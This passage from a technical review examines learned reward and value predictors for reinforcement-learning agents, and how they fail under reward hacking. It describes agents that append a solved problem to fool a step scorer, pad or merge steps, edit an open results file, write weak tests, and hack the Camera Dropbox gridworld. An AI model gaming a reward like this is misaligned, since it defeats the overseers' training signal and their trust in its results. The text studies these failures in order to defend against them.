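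Overrating grows slowly with the number of candidates, K. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that it grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\log K}$ if the errors are well behaved. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, going from 16 to 1,000 equally good candidates raises the overrating from 0.18 to about 0.32. The proof covers an agent that adapts its next attempt to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay the same size wherever the agent searches. Afrin and Shihab say that this condition can fail when a policy trains against the scorer, which is how an agent uses a value predictor.

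### Three kinds of shift

The agent's episodes can differ from the fitting data because of the environment, the agent's behaviour or the tasks.

#### From the patched environment to the original one

A patched copy may look different from the original in ways unrelated to the flaw. Opryshko and colleagues tested this in the gridworld Absent Supervisor by increasing the number of supervisors from one to ten. This changed only what the agent saw, but the reward model's predictions moved far from the correct values, and the screening rejected exploits less consistently. In another test, they removed two walls after the clean phase, which opened a shorter safe path. The agent learned a better route, but the screening again became less reliable.

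These were small networks that received the grid as a list of numbers, and a large language model would probably handle an extra supervisor better. Before using the predictor, developers can check for this shift by collecting honest episodes in the original environment, for example from a person or a trusted policy, and comparing the scores with the known outcomes.

#### From the old agent to the new one

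In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge each step of a math solution, then used its judgements to train an agent. The judging model was trained on solutions from a model that had not been trained against it. Each step's label was the majority vote of 16 checks by another language model. In a sample, these labels matched the researchers' judgement on 89% of steps.

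The agent nevertheless found inputs that the scorer misjudged. It ended its solution with an unrelated problem that it had already solved, and the scorer evaluated that problem instead of the real one. The agent earned perfect scores while its accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. When the reward depended on the share of correct steps, the agent split simple operations into many trivial steps. When another formula divided the reward by the number of steps, it put the whole solution into one step.

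The labels are unlikely to have taught the scorer to reward appended problems, because ordinary solutions rarely contain them, so separation can't prevent such failures. The researchers prevented appended problems with format rules that allowed one final answer and nothing after it. With those rules, their best scorer of this kind produced an agent that solved 47.4% of problems on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for an agent rewarded for matching the correct answers. The rules keep the agent's outputs similar to those the scorer learned from, but they prevent only the departures that developers anticipate.

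This shift is the hardest to test in advance because the agent doesn't exist yet. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines the gap as the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training distribution and its accuracy on the optimized agent's outputs. In its example, the reward model learns to treat length as a sign of quality, which may hold for ordinary answers but fails when the agent writes longer answers to raise its score.

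#### From old tasks to new ones

Held-out tasks and cross-fitting make every scored task new to the predictor. Rahman and colleagues' experiment suggests that this shift can be mild. Their scorer learned from 8,000 math problems, and the agent trained on 17,000 from the same collection, so more than half were new to the scorer. The failures came from the form of the agent's answers, not from unfamiliar problems. The shift may matter more when the new tasks are of a different kind. Ward and colleagues found that training on clean programming problems helped an agent with other programming exercises but helped little with an arithmetic puzzle.

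Developers can measure this shift directly by keeping another group of reliably graded tasks out of both the predictor's data and the agent's training. They should check how well the predictor ranks several actions from the same starting point, because it can have a low average error by recognizing easy tasks without predicting which action helps.

### Why some misranking is unavoidable

A patched environment is an imperfect model of the real one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that planning in such a model always carries some risk of misranking policies. It calls two models of an environment exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. On any sufficiently rich set of policies, every pair of models is exploitable unless they rank all policies identically or one of them ranks all policies equally.

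The proof considers small changes to a policy. If the two models' values rise fastest in different directions, some small change improves the policy under one model and worsens it under the other. The only exception is when the two values rise fastest in the same direction everywhere, in which case the models rank policies identically. The same result holds even among nearly optimal policies.

The theorem doesn't measure how bad the misranking is, but the paper also gives a bound, which depends on how far ahead the agent plans. Suppose the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, and the two models never differ by more than $\delta$ in the probability of what happens after a single action. With a discount factor of 0.9, later rewards matter for roughly 10 steps, and the bound on the largest confident misranking is about $100\delta$. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is about $10{,}000\delta$.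 If $\delta$ is 0.001, the bound is 0.1 out of a possible total reward of 10 at the lower discount factor and 10 out of a possible 100 at the higher one, so a copy that is accurate enough for short tasks may be too inaccurate for long ones.

MONA's short planning horizon doesn't help if the predictor supplies the foresight, because the predictor's labels already include the long-horizon error. But developers want the copy to disagree with the original about exploits, so the theorem is a concern only for disagreements that the patch introduced by accident. It also covers only environments with finitely many situations and actions, and it doesn't establish whether an agent would find the misranked policies in training.

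### Experiments with learned scorers

#### Critics far from the outcome

The prediction error is also large in familiar situations if the outcome is many steps away. In those cases, the value predictor that Liu and colleagues tested, which they call a critic, ranked actions barely better than chance.

In these October 2026 experiments on household tasks and web shopping, the critic's forecasts also explained less of the variation in outcomes when they were made further from the end of an episode. The critic's ranking improved unsteadily during training, and its loss fell at first and later rose. A single accuracy test at the start of training is therefore not enough, even when the predictor learns from the current agent's episodes. A frozen predictor fitted on older or filtered data would have this weakness in addition to the problem of the agent's shift away from that data.

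#### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

Heath's learned approval came from two simple classifiers. The agent trained on it compares with the agents in the original Camera Dropbox experiment as follows.

| Training signal | Hacked | Did what the designers wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with perfect approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approval | 0% | 11.9% |

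The agent with learned approval showed no hacking, but this is weak evidence that learned approval was safe. The agent trained for only 1,536 steps, or about 30 full-length episodes of 50 steps. The agents in the other two rows, which come from the original MONA researchers' released results, trained for about a million steps. An agent that hardly learns anything can't block a camera and push two boxes, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most configurations also used a single random seed.

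The experiment leaves two explanations open. Either the approval was good and the agent needed more training, or the classifiers were too poor for it to learn anything from them. A long run would help tell these apart, and it could also cause the hacking to return. Heath lists such runs as future work.

### Pessimism, ensembles and abstaining

#### Pessimistic scores

One remedy is to lower an action's score when the fitting data has little evidence about it. For example, developers could subtract $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ from a score based on $n$ similar episodes, which is the largest standard error that an average of $n$ pass-or-fail outcomes can have. If thorough tests passed in 60% of 800 episodes, their score drops from 0.60 to 0.58. The score of an open file that occurred in only 8 episodes drops from 0.30 to 0.12, and an action that never occurred gets the lowest possible score.

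Pessimism suits separated data because it reduces what the data has to cover. Earlier theory often required data on everything that any policy might do. To compete with a good policy, the method in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) needs data only on what that policy does. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a substantially weaker requirement. Clean episodes cover honest work and leave out exploits, so a pessimistic predictor can give exploits low scores without having seen any.

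The deduction also gives low scores to good but rare strategies. Suppose the agent redesigned a module in 8 episodes and 6 of them passed. The redesign's average of 0.75 is higher than the 0.60 for thorough tests, but after deductions the redesign scores 0.57 and thorough tests score 0.58. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) warns that too much pessimism makes an agent exclude good policies during training.

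Pessimism also doesn't correct labels. If 800 fitting episodes began with weak tests, their score falls only from 0.90 to 0.88.

A neural network has no table of counts, so developers need another way to measure how unfamiliar an input is. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) builds on a method that trains one network to copy the outputs of a fixed random network on familiar inputs. The trained network copies poorly on unfamiliar inputs, and the size of its mismatch with the fixed network becomes the penalty. The paper proves that this penalty improves the choice among several candidates, but only in a simplified setting that its authors say is not a realistic model of language.

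#### Several predictors

Developers can also train several predictors and average their scores, or use the lowest score. If $J$ predictors make errors with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the averaged error is

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\Big).$$

Suppose five predictors each have errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the average of the five predictions has an error with a standard deviation of 0.045, and the highest-scoring of 16 equally good candidates is overrated by 0.08, compared with 0.18 for a single predictor. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.077 and the candidate is still overrated by 0.14. With an unlimited number of such correlated predictors, it would still be overrated by 0.125.

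Afrin and Shihab prove that the predictors' scores alone can't reveal the error they share, since disagreement shows only the errors they don't share. They also tested every combination of five language-model judges on math problems with up to 32 candidate answers. Compared with using a single judge, averaging all five reduced the overrating of the chosen answer by 0.107 on a common scale, but raised the share of chosen answers that were correct by only 2.8 percentage points. The model that wrote the answers solved just 3% of the problems, so the judges had few correct answers to choose from, and the result may not apply to stronger models.

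Earlier work on reward models found the same pattern. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) reported that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the members made similar errors. Ensembles whose members differed from the start of pretraining did better than those that differed only in fine-tuning. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using the lowest score in the ensemble or subtracting a penalty for disagreement prevented overoptimization when a model picked the best of several answers. Under reinforcement learning, preventing it completely also required a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

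If all members of an ensemble are fitted on the same filtered episodes, they are all affected by the same gaps and wrong labels. They would all learn 0.90 for weak tests and agree closely. Fitting the members on data separated in different ways, such as one on patched environments and another on reference rollouts, should make their errors less alike, though none of these studies tried it.

#### Withholding the foresight reward

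A predictor can also abstain in situations where it is unreliable, so that the agent gets no foresight reward from it. Liu and colleagues use a gradual version, scaling the predictor's credit by the product of two measures, each limited to between 0 and 1. One compares the predictor's squared error with that of a constant forecast equal to the average success rate, and the other measures how much of the variation in outcomes the predictor explains. Removing this weighting lowered the agent's average score from 51.75 to 48.00 on one tool-use benchmark and from 49.12 to 45.83 on another.

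With flawed rewards, however, this check would favour the wrong predictor. Suppose the agent leaves the results file open and passes 86% of the time because it usually edits it. A clean predictor that gives this start its honest value of 0.30 has a squared error of 0.43 against the measured outcomes, while a contaminated predictor that gives 0.86 has an error of 0.12. The check would therefore reduce or remove the clean predictor's influence. Developers should measure reliability on separated episodes instead, even though these are less like what the agent does now.

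They also have to decide what the agent receives instead. If the missing score counts as zero while other actions earn 0.60, abstaining is the harshest form of pessimism. Falling back on the overseer's judgement, as the original MONA does, keeps the agent's incentives sensible but loses outcome information in unfamiliar situations, where it might have been most useful.

### Refitting on new episodes

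The most direct remedy for unfamiliar inputs is to collect new episodes from the current agent and refit the predictor. If those episodes come straight from the flawed environment, exploits can again affect the labels. For this reason, Opryshko and colleagues froze the reward model in their comparison without screening, even though a frozen model can collapse, as they saw in one running task. A model that kept learning without screening would fit the false bonus, and the agent would end up like an ordinary learner.

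Contamination can enter even if the agent rarely takes the setup action. Suppose the first predictor learned from a patched copy in which 100 episodes left the results file open, with an average label of 0.30. It scores the open file low, so the agent now leaves it open in only 2% of its episodes, but it still edits the file in 80% of those. After 6,000 new episodes in the original environment, the developers have 120 more examples of an open file, with an average label of 0.86. The combined label is

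$$\frac{100 \times 0.30 + 120 \times 0.86}{220} \approx 0.61,$$

which is just above the 0.60 for thorough tests. The refitted predictor then rewards the agent for leaving the file open, the agent does so more often, and the next refit contains far more exploits. If the developers discarded the old data at the first refit, the label would jump to 0.86 at once.

Refitting is safer if every round uses the same separation as the first. The current agent can produce the situations, so the data reflects its latest behaviour, and a reference policy can finish the episodes in a patched environment. Each refit needs new rollouts, and the patches have to be updated as the agent changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out more generally that repairing an evaluator during training also changes what the agent trains against.

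Refitting naturally follows pessimism. A pessimistic predictor gives low scores to unfamiliar strategies at first, and the developers can then run some of these strategies under separation to find out which are good. The module redesign that lost by 0.01 would win after a few dozen more honest episodes with the same success rate.

### Combining separations

Each separation misses some reward hacks that another can catch. In the programming example, suppose a reference policy finishes the episodes and edits an open results file 5% of the time. A detector then catches 80% of the remaining exploits, and assume for now that it also catches 80% of the wrong programs that pass weak tests.

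| Fitting data | Thorough tests | Results file left open | Weak tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own episodes | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Agent's own episodes, flagged ones deleted | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Reference policy finishes | 0.60 | 0.335 | 0.90 |
| Reference policy finishes, flagged episodes deleted | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.81 |
| Reference policy finishes, flagged episodes count as failures | 0.60 | 0.295 | 0.42 |

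With the reference policy and deletion, the label for the open file is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.2}{0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.2} \approx 0.31.$$

Nearly all of the reduction in the label comes from the reference policy; the detector contributes only about 0.03. The detector matters more if the reference policy behaves worse than expected. For example, if the agent leaves behind a script that leads the reference policy to cheat half the time, the label is 0.65 without a detector and 0.42 with one.

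The label for writing weak tests stays at 0.81 because neither using a reference policy nor deleting flagged episodes corrects for honest mistakes that pass. The agent therefore still gains 0.21 by writing weak tests. Counting flagged episodes as failures lowers the label to 0.42, but only if the detector recognizes wrong programs as well as cheating.

Adding hidden tests makes the requirement easier to meet. If they catch a quarter of the wrong programs, the detector has to recognize only a third of the rest, instead of half of all wrong programs, to bring weak tests down to 0.60. Two mediocre measures can be enough together if they don't miss the same programs.

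Combinations of measures also differ in how much data they leave. Reference rollouts, a grader that ignores the results file and zero rewards for flagged episodes all keep the suspicious actions in the fitting data with better labels. Locked files and deleted episodes remove those actions, so using several such measures together leaves the predictor without data on more of what the agent may do. A label of 0.31 for the open file is 0.29 below the label for thorough tests. The predictor is certain to rank the two correctly only if its error on each is below about 0.145, half that gap. The error can grow well beyond that when an agent visits some situations 20 times as often as the fitting data did.
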